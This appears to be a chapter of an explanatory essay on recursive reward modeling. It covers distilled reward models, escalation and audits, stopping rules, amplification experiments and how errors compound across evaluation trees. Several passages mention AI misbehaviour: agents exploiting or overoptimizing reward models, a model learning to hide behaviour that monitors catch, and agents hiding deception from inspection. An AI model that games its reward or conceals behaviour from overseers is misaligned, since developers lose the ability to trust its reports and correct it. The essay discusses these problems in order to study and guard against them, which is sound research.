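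The quality of the tree's verdicts therefore has to justify distillation. If a single reasoning judge evaluates a task about as well as the tree does, using that judge directly is simpler and avoids distillation error. If the tree is much better, perhaps because it includes experts or experiments that take a day to run, a distilled model can be the better choice despite this error. Before training the agent, developers can compare the judge and the distilled model on held-out verdicts. They should also compare them on the highest-scoring of many outputs, since training will move the agent towards outputs like those.

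## When the tree is consulted again

A distilled reward model can score every output of a training run, but the tree can still judge a small share of them. Suppose the developers of the transit agent can afford 20,000 verdicts in total. If they spend them all before training starts, they won't find out whether the agent later exploits the reward model. They could instead divide the verdicts among four uses:

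| Use | Verdicts | Which designs the tree judges |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 10,000 | The starting agent's designs, for many different cities |
| Fresh labels | 5,000 | The current agent's designs, 1,000 in each of five rounds |
| Escalation | 2,000 | Designs on which the reward model is unsure |
| Audits | 3,000 | In each round, 400 random designs and 200 with very high scores |

The numbers are invented, but any such plan uses the tree's verdicts for three purposes. Developers train the reward model on the initial and fresh verdicts. An escalated verdict replaces the reward model's score for one design, and an audit measures how often the reward model is wrong. Escalated designs are unusually difficult, so developers can't use them to estimate how well the reward model does on the rest.

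### Why old verdicts lose value

The initial verdicts cover the kinds of output that the agent wrote before training. If the quality of the starting agent's designs follows a normal distribution, only about 230 of the 10,000 designs are more than two standard deviations better than average. If training then raises the agent's average by two standard deviations, half of its new designs will be in the range that those 230 verdicts cover. The reward model will have to distinguish good designs from excellent ones after training mostly on bad and mediocre ones.

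*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason a reward model's scores can become unreliable at the high end. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a remedy, which is to train the best agent possible, have people compare its outputs, and train a new reward model on the comparisons. This produced many more examples among the highest-quality responses. One concern was that training makes an agent's outputs less varied, so the new comparisons may cover a narrower range.

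*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) retrained its reward model 19 times during a run of two million episodes, each time on all the labels collected so far. Collecting new labels during training was important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks, such as writing in a particular style. The starting agent's texts may already contain most of what a reward model needs to learn about style, whereas a summarising agent can start making new kinds of mistakes as it changes.

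### One round of labels or several

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated collection with a gold model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round. An agent with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair. A reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned to predict the choices, and the agent trained against it. The trained agent then wrote the pairs for the next round, for four rounds in total.

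In the first round, the gold score collapsed when the agent had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The freshness of the labels must have contributed to this improvement, although four rounds also produce four times as many labels. When Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, which is no more data than the first reward model had, these models also prevented the collapse. Keeping all the old labels worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. That makes sense if the agent returns to its starting point at the beginning of each round, because it then passes through the range that the old labels cover.

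*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained alongside one agent may not work for a new one. The reward model has learned to correct the first agent's mistakes, and a second agent may make different ones. Developers who want to reuse a distilled reward model should therefore test it on the new agent's outputs.

A larger experiment compared collecting all the labels at once with collecting them continually. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma agents with 9 billion parameters and simulated human choices with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the continual version, the agent answered 64 requests, the simulator chose between two answers to each, and both the agent and the reward model being trained changed slightly before the next 64 requests. The best continual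 method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match an agent trained with 200,000 labels collected in advance.

Continual collection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The method also chose which answers to compare by how uncertain the reward model was, and it added a small positive amount to every training signal because performance eventually collapsed without it. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on choosing comparisons reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five. They also project that a million labels would match a billion collected in advance, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 in the experiment.

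An evaluation tree could keep up with this schedule if enough people were available. Collecting 20,000 verdicts in batches of 64 takes 313 batches. If 64 people work in parallel and each verdict takes ten minutes, training pauses for about 52 hours in total. A tree whose helpers run day-long experiments would need to deliver its verdicts in a few large rounds instead.

### Choosing outputs by uncertainty

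When developers collect fresh labels, they can pick outputs at random or use active learning, which means trying to pick the outputs that would teach the reward model most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including choosing the examples on which a model is least certain, those on which several models disagree, and those likely to change the model most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers can also choose who judges each case, since annotators differ in reliability. In an evaluation tree, they could send designs with difficult tunnels to a person who understands tunnels.

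There are two common ways to measure uncertainty. One is to train a reward model on comparisons, so that it predicts the probability that the tree will prefer A to B. A prediction near 50% then signals uncertainty, provided the probabilities are well calibrated. The other is to train an ensemble of reward models, or to give one model several output layers that start from different random parameters, as Asghari and colleagues did, and compare the scores. If five models score a design 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, the scores are close. If they score it 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is the same but the verdict is much harder to predict.

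The ensemble can also distinguish two reasons for an average prediction of 50%. If all five models predict 50%, the tree itself is probably divided, and another verdict would add little. If their predictions range from 10% to 90%, a verdict would show which models are wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) found that such uncertainty estimates depend heavily on the model that training starts from, and that a model already tuned for reward modeling is usually a better starting point than a general one.

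Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth comparing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards because they are the most ambiguous. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, prefer pairs with a large predicted gap in quality because these provide a good signal for training an agent. Their selection methods matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels.

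The best choice probably depends on how noisy the tree is. If the tree prefers A to B in 52% of its runs, establishing which one it prefers would take about 2,400 runs, or $36,000, and the answer would hardly matter. Consulting the tree about a predicted tie is more useful when it turns out to have a strong preference, but the developers don't know that in advance.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) points out that reducing a reward model's uncertainty about some situations can affect the trained agent much more than reducing it about others. For example, if the agent never proposes a monorail, verdicts on monorails are wasted even if the reward model is very unsure about them.

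### Looking for confident mistakes

None of these methods finds errors that the reward model makes confidently. Suppose that in the initial verdicts, designs with longer tunnels were usually better, and no tunnel was longer than ten kilometres. Five reward models trained on these verdicts may all give a very high score to a useless 80-kilometre tunnel. They agree because they were trained on the same data, so their agreement is not evidence that the tree would approve the design.

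In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat choosing which cases to oversee as a separate problem. They want developers to obtain good oversight, use it to guide the model's behaviour, and work out where they need oversight for the model to behave well robustly. They call this last task robust training and name uncertainty estimation among the techniques that could help.

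Active learning finds cases where a model is unsure, while adversarial training searches for cases where it fails and then trains it on them. To apply adversarial training to a distilled reward model, developers could train a second agent to write designs that the reward model scores as highly as possible, have the tree judge the best-scoring ones, and add the rejected designs to the training data. The second agent doesn't have to produce anything useful, so developers can train it much harder than the agent they intend to use and find exploits early.

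The search helps only with the exploits it finds, and if the tree also approves an exploit, the developers will add it to the training data as a good design. In the part of their plan about people misusing AI, Shah and colleagues recommend having separate teams build and attack a safeguard, so that the teams share fewer blind spots. The same precaution seems sensible here.

### Escalation with a guarantee

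Fresh labels improve the reward model for later outputs, while escalation corrects the score of the current one. The reward model scores an output, and if its confidence is below a threshold, a more expensive judge decides instead. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this method while training agents. They sent pairs of responses to a strong AI judge when the reward model was unsure about them, which worked significantly better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

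Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the threshold so that the accepted verdicts come with a guarantee. The user sets a maximum rate of disagreement with people, α, and an acceptable risk, δ, that the guarantee fails. The procedure needs a calibration set, which is a sample of cases that people have already judged:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as a confidence of 0.999.
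2. Take the calibration cases that exceed it and count how often the judge disagreed with people.
3. Calculate an upper bound, the highest true rate of disagreement that would still produce so few disagreements with probability δ.
4. If the bound is below α, loosen the threshold and repeat. Stop at the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%. A strict threshold accepts 200 calibration cases, with 12 disagreements. The observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 8.8%, so this threshold passes. A looser threshold accepts 300 cases, with 27 disagreements. The observed rate of 9% is under the limit, but the upper bound of 11.5% is over it, so the procedure keeps the stricter threshold.

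Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, in order of increasing price. To measure confidence, they prompted each judge several times with examples of different annotators' choices and averaged the resulting probabilities. If even GPT-4 was not confident enough, the system gave no verdict. They repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 cases for calibration.

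On conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the system judged 63.2% of the pairs, and GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of those. The system met the target in 91.0% of the divisions, close to the guaranteed 90%. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, it judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of the divisions. When the threshold was chosen from the observed rate alone, without the upper bound, the system met the chatbot target only about half the time.

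Developers could use the same method with a distilled reward model as the judge and the tree's verdicts in place of human labels. At these rates, between a third and a half of all cases would still go to the tree, and the tree would also be unreliable on some of them. People agreed with the majority of annotators 81.5% of the time on pairs the system declined to judge, and 90.2% of the time on those it judged.

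The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the later cases come from the same distribution, and training breaks this assumption because the agent's outputs change with every update. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change by calibrating on some chatbots' outputs and testing on others'. The system still met its 85% target in 91.0% of the trials, although it judged only 55.4% of the pairs. But none of those chatbots had trained against the judges. An agent in training may move towards outputs on which the reward model is confidently wrong, so developers would need to recalibrate with fresh verdicts from the tree.

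The guarantee also covers only the average over all accepted cases, so a reward model can agree with the tree on 95% of accepted designs and still be wrong about every design with a very long tunnel.

### How many cases need a stronger judge

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested escalation with more recent models. The cheap judge was Jev, which did best among the single-pass judges in Subramanian's tests, and the stronger one was GPT-6 Astra. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the pair went to GPT-6 if Jev's average probability for its choice was below the threshold. The table shows, in percent, accuracy on pairs not used to choose the threshold, the share of pairs escalated, and the cost relative to using GPT-6 for every pair.

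| Test pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | With escalation | Escalated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| Live test on new pairs (570) | 76.1 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 |

The threshold was 0.9 in the first three rows. The escalated pairs contained 85% of Jev's errors, so it was wrong on about 2% of the pairs it decided. The combination could beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes. In the live test Jev was much weaker, so most pairs had to go to GPT-6, and the saving shrank to a quarter.

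For the live test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds with a cautious rule. On 100 labelled pairs from each source, they recorded a difference *d* for each pair: 1 if only the combination was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right, and 0 otherwise. They accepted a threshold only if

*d̄* − 1.645 *s* / √*n* ≥ −0.02,

where *d̄* is the average difference, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of pairs. On one source, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on the labelled pairs, but the lower bound was a loss of 4.3 points, so the rule chose 0.95. In simulations with about 100 labels, thresholds chosen by the average alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of cases. The cautious rule reduced this to about 5%.

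Li and colleagues also found that, as one would expect, confident mistakes limit what a confidence threshold can catch. When the worse response was the more elaborate one, Jev was wrong on 26 of the 151 pairs for which its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 7 of 136 when the styles matched. On general responses with no reference text, Jev was right only 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence there was unrelated to its errors, so no threshold would have helped.

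Escalating to a tree is much more expensive than escalating to GPT-6. If 31.5% of the transit agent's 2,000,000 designs went to the tree, the verdicts would cost about 9.5 million dollars. The 2,000 verdicts set aside for escalation are enough for one design in 1,000. A reasoning judge, added as a third level, could decide most of the uncertain designs. The reward model would send them to the judge, which would send the few it could not settle to the tree. At the prices in this test, 630,000 judgments by GPT-6 would cost about 7,700 dollars, though judging transit designs would cost more because they are longer.

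Escalation could also change what the agent learns. It corrects many of the reward model's low-confidence errors, so most of the errors that still earn the agent a reward will be high-confidence ones. Developers can't rely on escalation to find those, so they also need to check some high-confidence scores.

### Auditing at random

A random audit does not depend on the reward model's confidence. Developers draw outputs from everything the current agent writes, send them to the tree and count how often the reward model agrees. If it agrees on 90% of 400 outputs, the 95% margin of error is

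1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.029,

so the true rate of agreement is probably between 87% and 93%. These 400 verdicts cost 6,000 dollars. Halving the margin would take 1,600 verdicts and cost 24,000.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. If the 400 designs consist of ten for each of 40 cities, the reward model may be wrong about most of the designs for some cities. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors on designs for the same city, the 400 designs give about as much information as 143 independent ones, and the margin grows to 4.9 points. One design for each of 400 cities would be a much better sample.

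For rare and serious failures, the useful number is an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the tree finds no failures in 3,000 random outputs. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Jung and colleagues calculate their upper bound in the same way, and here the sample has no errors. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 2,000 failures in 2,000,000 outputs. The bound also applies only to the distribution the sample came from, and the agent may fail much more often after another round of training.

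An audit also needs a separate sample of the highest-scoring outputs. Among 400 random designs, only about four come from the top 1% of scores. If the reward model is wrong about half of those, the audit will catch about two errors there, which would be easy to miss among 40 errors overall. A sample of 200 designs from the top 1% would put the error rate at about 50%, give or take seven points. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so errors that are rare now could soon affect much of what the agent writes.

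Wolf and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's. They argued that comparing averages misses differences among the highest rewards, which affect training most. The difference between the distributions grew again at high KL divergence in all four rounds, even though the averages had moved closer together.

Developers should report the two samples separately. If they want one overall figure, they have to weight the top 1% of outputs at 1%, because those outputs make up a third of the audit.

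Developers also have to decide whether to train on the verdicts afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used its validation labels only to evaluate the current agent, so it could also add them to the reward model's training data, which saves money. The next audit then needs new outputs, because the reward model has learned the old answers. Shah and colleagues raise the more serious concern that if developers train on behaviour that a monitoring system finds, the AI may learn to hide that behaviour instead of giving it up. It may therefore be worth keeping some audits out of training, particularly those that look for deception.

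### When to stop training

A rising reward cannot show that training should continue, because the reward also rises during overoptimization. Developers can have the tree compare the current agent's designs with those of an earlier version for the same cities. If the reward model's average score has risen but the tree prefers the new designs in only 44% of 400 pairs (95% interval: 39% to 49%), the new agent is probably worse and training should stop. If the tree prefers the new designs in 52% of pairs (47% to 57%), there is no clear improvement. Further training against the same reward model is then hard to justify, and the developers should collect fresh labels first.

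The reward model's agreement with the tree on the highest-scoring designs can drop before the agent's average output gets worse, so a drop is an earlier warning. Developers could stop if the two agree on fewer than, say, 80% of a sample of these designs. One confirmed case of a severe failure, such as an invented safety test, should be enough to stop.

They should set these limits before training starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. Repeated checks will cause some false alarms. If the agent's quality never changes, the chance that at least one of five independent comparisons falls significantly below 50% is about 12%. A false alarm delays training and requires another few hundred verdicts, which is a much smaller problem than training on a reward that no longer tracks the tree's judgement.

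Training should also pause when the verdicts fall behind schedule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* scheduled how many labels it needed by each point in training, and paused training whenever it had too few. Without such a rule, a delay in the tree means the agent trains for longer against an outdated reward model.

After stopping, the developers must choose which version of the agent to continue from. Wolf and colleagues found that agents were hard to correct once they had exploited a reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's agent, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with newly trained reward models. Averaging the parameters of the old and new agents helped in general, but not for the worst affected agents. Returning to the starting agent in every round was the most reliable choice, although it discarded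 what the agent had learned in between.

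## Using distilled models as helpers in the next tree

Wolf and colleagues trained agents for four rounds, but the same gold model judged every round. In the proposals of 2018 the judge changes as well, because each trained agent joins the tree that judges its successor. For transit planning, the cycle might run like this:

1. People judge short passenger forecasts, which they can check without help. A reward model *r*₁ learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train an agent *A*₁ against it.
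2. *A*₁ becomes a helper. It forecasts the demand for each proposed transit line, and people use its forecasts to judge the designs. A new reward model *r*₂ learns from these verdicts, and *A*₂ trains against it to design lines.
3. *A*₂ becomes a helper in its turn. When people judge a plan for a whole city's network, *A*₂ designs an alternative to each line, so that they can see whether the plan's version is any good.

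A distilled reward model can also be a helper itself. For example, *r*₁ could score the passenger forecast that comes with each design.

In both cases, one call to a model replaces a full evaluation by the previous tree. If every tree makes ten calls, the third tree's verdict rests indirectly on 1,000 checks. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the final agent would approximate an exponentially large team of people. But a mistake in an early model can likewise affect many later verdicts.

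### The argument by induction

The argument for the cycle resembles a proof by induction. It starts from the premise that people can judge the first task alone, so *A*₁ turns out well. It then assumes that if *A*ₖ₋₁ is a good helper, people who work with it judge well, *r*ₖ reproduces their verdicts, and training against *r*ₖ produces a good *A*ₖ. Every later agent would then be good too, even on tasks far beyond what people can judge unaided.

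The step assumes that the tree overlooks nothing important, that the reward model copies it faithfully, and that the agent doesn't exploit the remaining errors. In practice, each assumption is only roughly true. A proof by induction breaks down if each step makes the result slightly worse, because the small losses can add up. The argument therefore holds only if the total error stays bounded however often the cycle repeats. The original proposal for recursive reward modeling left open whether it does.

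A simple model shows what the premise requires. Let *e*ₖ be the share of wrong verdicts in round *k*. Suppose the errors of the previous round carry over with a factor *c*, and each round adds new errors δ:

*e*ₖ = *c* *e*ₖ₋₁ + δ.

If *c* is less than 1, the error rate never exceeds δ/(1 − *c*), provided it starts below that. With δ = 1%, the error rate settles at 2% if *c* = 0.5, reaches 10% after ten rounds if *c* = 1, and reaches 31% after five rounds if *c* = 2. So the trees have to correct some of their helpers' errors rather than pass them all on unchanged.

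### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the answer-copying version of the cycle on five small tasks from computer science. An agent *X* received a set of facts, such as the connections in a network, and answered questions about them. A short hand-written program, *H*, took the place of a person and split each question into simpler ones. *H* never had access to all the facts at once, but it could look up single facts and always got correct answers.

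| Task | How *H* splits the question | Questions *H* had to work through |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate one variable in a list of 64 definitions | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables it uses | 6,000 |
| Apply a rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times | Apply it half as many times, then do the same again | 7,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with gaps | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
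| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Four processes ran in parallel:

1. *H* answered sample questions with the help of *X*, and the system recorded each subquestion and final answer.
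2. A separate model, *H*′, learned from these records to split questions and combine replies as *H* did.
3. *H*′ then took over from *H* and, together with *X*, answered many more questions.
4. *X* learned to predict these answers directly, without going through the subquestions.

*X* learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model that learned from the correct answers. This is a strong result because *X* had no answer key for the harder questions. Each question took about twice as much computation because the system had to generate its own training answers.

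*H*′ accounts for most of the saving in expert effort. It only had to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which took at most tens of thousands of examples. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more examples, because imitating a person might require a good language model, but they still thought that learning to split a task would generally take less effort than learning to solve it.

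They also measured how accuracy changed with depth on the rearrangement task. *X* was always somewhat less accurate than the combination of *H*′ and *X* that it imitated. At each depth, that combination was slightly less accurate than *X* was one level below, because it needed several correct replies at once. To apply a rearrangement 32 times, the system applies it 16 times and then another 16, and normally both replies have to be right. This corresponds to *c* = 2 in the simple model. Applying the rearrangement 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times makes five levels, so if each level added 1% of new errors, about 31% of the top-level answers would be wrong. With 0.1% per level, about 3% would be wrong. *X* therefore has to become very accurate on small questions before it can learn large ones.

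The design kept errors down in other ways too. The replies about single facts, at the lowest level of the tree, were always correct. On the network task, *H* also checked some of the replies it received. If *X* named a point as the next one on a route, *H* tested whether it was connected to the starting point. If two candidates passed, *H* asked for the distance from each and kept the closer one. The copies of *X* that answered subquestions used parameters averaged over the previous 1,000 training batches, which early tests suggested made training more stable.

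A transit tree would have few of these advantages. Its lowest helpers can misread a map, and nobody has a program that always splits the evaluation of a design correctly. The 2018 experiments also didn't test human judgement or optimization against a reward model. They do show that the loop can remain stable while the standard it learns from keeps changing.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used real people and a reward model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their agents were versions of GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so a program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. An agent summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries,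 usually with two more levels above them.

Wu and colleagues trained the agent on single nodes of this tree, each made up of one summary and the text it was based on. People first wrote example summaries for the agent to imitate. Then the agent wrote several summaries for a node, and people compared them in pairs. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained against it with a KL penalty. The researchers repeated these steps many times, using their best available agent to write the lower-level summaries for the next batch.

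Earlier agents thus helped people judge the work of later ones. Someone comparing two second-level summaries read about a dozen short summaries instead of the original pages. At the top of the tree, this saved people from reading the full book, which took more than 12 hours on average. Reading a book and then writing a summary, which took another hour, took over 50 times as long as the work on a single node. In the time needed for 100,000 single-node examples and comparisons, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

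At first, people worked only on passages from the beginning of each book. They then added the first second-level summary, which together with the passages below it forms what Wu and colleagues call the first subtree. An agent trained only on this subtree could summarise whole books about as well as one trained on nodes from the entire tree, so people may not have to judge every part of a large tree. But every node in this tree is a summarisation task. In a tree with more varied tasks, a reward model that has learned to judge passenger forecasts would probably be less useful for judging tunnels.

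For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the agents had not been trained on. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the agents' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best agent's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. Wu and colleagues describe this as matching human quality on about 5% of books. On average, the human summaries were significantly better.

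### What went wrong higher in the tree

The summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries of single nodes at any level, because they contained mistakes from every level below. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the agent saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

An agent higher in the tree can't discover such a mistake because it reads only the summary. The human judges couldn't discover it either, because they compared each summary with the text the agent had been given. A second-level summary that faithfully repeated the false proposal would have counted as accurate, and the reward model then learned to approve it. Wu and colleagues thought that letting people consult the original book, with the lower summaries as an aid, might have helped. They decided against this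 because of the agents' short reading limit and the extra work for the judges.

The summaries also lost some information as they moved up the tree. A novel may show growing resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the agent at the top never learns about what may be the main theme. Many current models can read a whole novel at once and would not need such a tree because of length alone, but the same loss can occur wherever helpers condense evidence before passing it on.

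Training on the higher nodes helped less than Wu and colleagues had hoped. Agents trained on the full tree were not clearly better than agents trained on the first subtree, and the last large agent was noticeably worse than the one before it. This may be partly because the verdicts became noisier, since people agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Training may also have given too little weight to the original passages, which made up only a third of the training tasks but the vast majority of the nodes in a book. But neither explanation fits well with the last agent doing worse at every level. Wu and colleagues had no good hypothesis for this and could not rule out a bug.

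Wu and colleagues also expected trouble from a distribution shift that the agent itself causes. Each new agent learned to combine summaries that an earlier agent had written. When it summarises a whole book, its higher nodes receive its own summaries instead, which may be better but differ from those in training. The shift is larger higher in the tree because more of the levels below have changed. They did not measure it systematically, but they generally found that further training on passages alone also improved the second-level summaries. For this reason, they trained the lower nodes first and moved up once the results looked reasonable.

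The same shift can affect a distilled reward model. Suppose *r*₂ learned to score transit lines from their designs and *A*₁'s forecasts. If developers replace *A*₁ with a better forecaster that reports more uncertainty, *r*₂ may score good designs too low because their forecasts are less confident. Developers who upgrade a helper should test every reward model that uses its output, and perhaps collect new verdicts.

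Reinforcement learning also made the agents' writing less varied. At one point, an agent strongly favoured summaries that began with somebody "reflecting" on something. Wu and colleagues therefore started each round of reinforcement learning from their latest imitation-trained agent instead of the best agent so far. Later experiments by Wolf and colleagues also supported returning to an earlier starting point.

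The book experiment covers only part of the full cycle. It divided the task of writing a summary, whereas an evaluation tree divides the task of judging one. The reward model predicted one person's choice at one node, and each summary earned a reward only for its own quality, not for improving the summary of the whole book. Wu and colleagues also did not train a single model to replace the tree, and pointed out that doing so would have saved little computation because most of the work was at the lowest level. They did show that people can train agents on larger pieces of work with help from earlier agents, though much of the quality was lost at higher levels of the tree.

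### How fast errors accumulate

If each round of the cycle preserves 98% of the correct verdicts and nothing repairs the rest, about 82% (0.98¹⁰) remain correct after ten rounds. This estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that each error affects only one later verdict. If a tree needs ten correct findings and each helper is wrong 1% of the time, the tree's verdict is wrong 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If a model copies this tree perfectly and then supplies all ten findings for the next tree, the next tree's verdict is wrong 63% of the time.

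Redundancy can repair some of the damage. Suppose three helpers answer the same question, each is wrong 2% of the time, and the tree accepts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 2% of the time, just like a single helper. The table shows what this means over ten rounds when each round passes on one majority verdict.

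| Helpers in each round | Errors per round | Correct verdicts left after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One helper | 2% | 82% |
| Three that share all their errors | 2% | 82% |
| Three that share half their errors | 1.03% | 90% |
| Three with independent errors | 0.12% | 99% |

Even partly shared errors remove most of the benefit of consulting several helpers. Real helpers probably share many errors, since Kohli's nine language models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Three copies of the same distilled reward model would give identical scores to the same input, so consulting all three would add nothing to consulting one.

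Larger trees also need more redundancy. Suppose a tree needs ten correct findings and puts each question to three independent helpers, each wrong with probability *e*. Two of the three have to fail on the same question to cause an error, so for small *e* the tree is wrong about 10 × 3*e*² = 30*e*² of the time. If the helpers are wrong 1% of the time, the tree is wrong 0.3% of the time. If a perfect copy of that tree supplies the next set of helpers, the next tree is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But if the first helpers are wrong 5% of the time, the error rate rises to 7% and then to 13%. The error rate falls with each round if the first helpers are wrong less than about 3.5% of the time, and rises if they are wrong more often.

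Distillation is never perfect, so each round adds new errors. In the same example, where the helpers start with a 1% error rate, the rate settles at about 0.6% if distillation adds half a percentage point per round. If distillation adds a full point, the rate never settles, reaching 2.0% after five rounds, 3.7% after ten and 53% after fourteen. Developers who watched only the first ten rounds would see a slow rise and get little warning of the collapse.

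These figures depend on invented error rates and on the assumption that one wrong finding ruins a verdict. In a real tree, many findings matter little, and a person at the root may notice a nonsensical one. But the example shows that a few successful rounds are weak evidence that the next few will succeed.

### Combining helpers to make failures rarer

Reliability amplification means combining several agents that usually behave well into a group that fails less often. The essay *universality and security amplification* deals mainly with failures of intention in groups made up of copies of one person. Its example is someone who honestly tries to help almost every day, but on one day in a million feels an urge to cause a disaster. The aim is a group that would want this on only one day in a billion. The essay argues that this is probably possible, because a large group of such copies is very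 unlikely to contain more than one that has gone wrong at the same time.

In one scheme, three agents discuss a problem and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If one agent has gone wrong, the other two can still prevent a disaster, provided they recognise good proposals more often than chance.

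Choosing an answer to an open question by vote is harder than taking the majority of three calculations, because the question can have many good answers. Suppose an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the other agents cannot tell which answers are good, no vote among them can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Voting also fails if a bad agent is much more capable than the others and can make its proposal look best. Discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the problem.

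Verdicts are easier to combine than plans because helpers' marks, or their choices between two designs, can be compared directly. Critiques and summaries are open-ended, so a tree that relies on them has to combine outputs that are harder to compare.

A reward model also provides some protection against rare random failures, because it learns the average verdict. If the tree's verdict is nonsense in a random 1% of cases, the average shifts by at most 1% of the scale, so terrible designs still get low scores. A small experiment with the 2018 method found a related effect: a tiny model that learned easy tasks from an unreliable overseer became more reliable than the overseer. The researcher reported that most of the other results confirmed what he expected or were useless because of mistakes in the setup, and that he left the field early in the project, which was meant to go on to reinforcement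 learning.

Voting and averaging don't help when the same input makes every copy fail. If all the helpers approve any design whose report uses a certain format, the reward model learns to approve the format too, and the next agent learns to use it. Correcting this error requires either a helper with different weaknesses or evidence from outside the tree. *H* had such evidence in the 2018 experiments because it could always look up a fact. Developers of a real tree could keep a set of tasks that people can judge without help, like the passenger forecasts of the first round, and test every later tree on them. A rising error rate on these easy tasks would be a clear warning, but a stable one would be only mildly reassuring because the later trees exist to judge harder tasks.

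Hubinger describes a check on the models themselves for the answer-copying version. Whenever the developers update the helper model, and with it the standard that the agent learns to imitate, a person working with a model examines the agent for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using tools for inspecting its internal computation and inputs designed to make it fail. Together, the person and the model are always at least as strong as the systems the agent has learned to imitate, but the agent may become stronger than these systems if it finds a much more efficient way to do what they do. An agent that has already become deceptive might hide it, so the checks have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it begins.

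### Good helpers in a bad tree

A tree can also go wrong without any of its helpers making a mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a critique of Christiano's approach with his replies. The critique describes a hypothetical case in which many good people each carry out small steps of a long computation that none of them understands. Their good intentions don't affect the result, because none of them can tell whether the computation will do good or harm. Similarly, each helper in a large tree might correctly approve its part of a plan that no helper understands well enough to object to.

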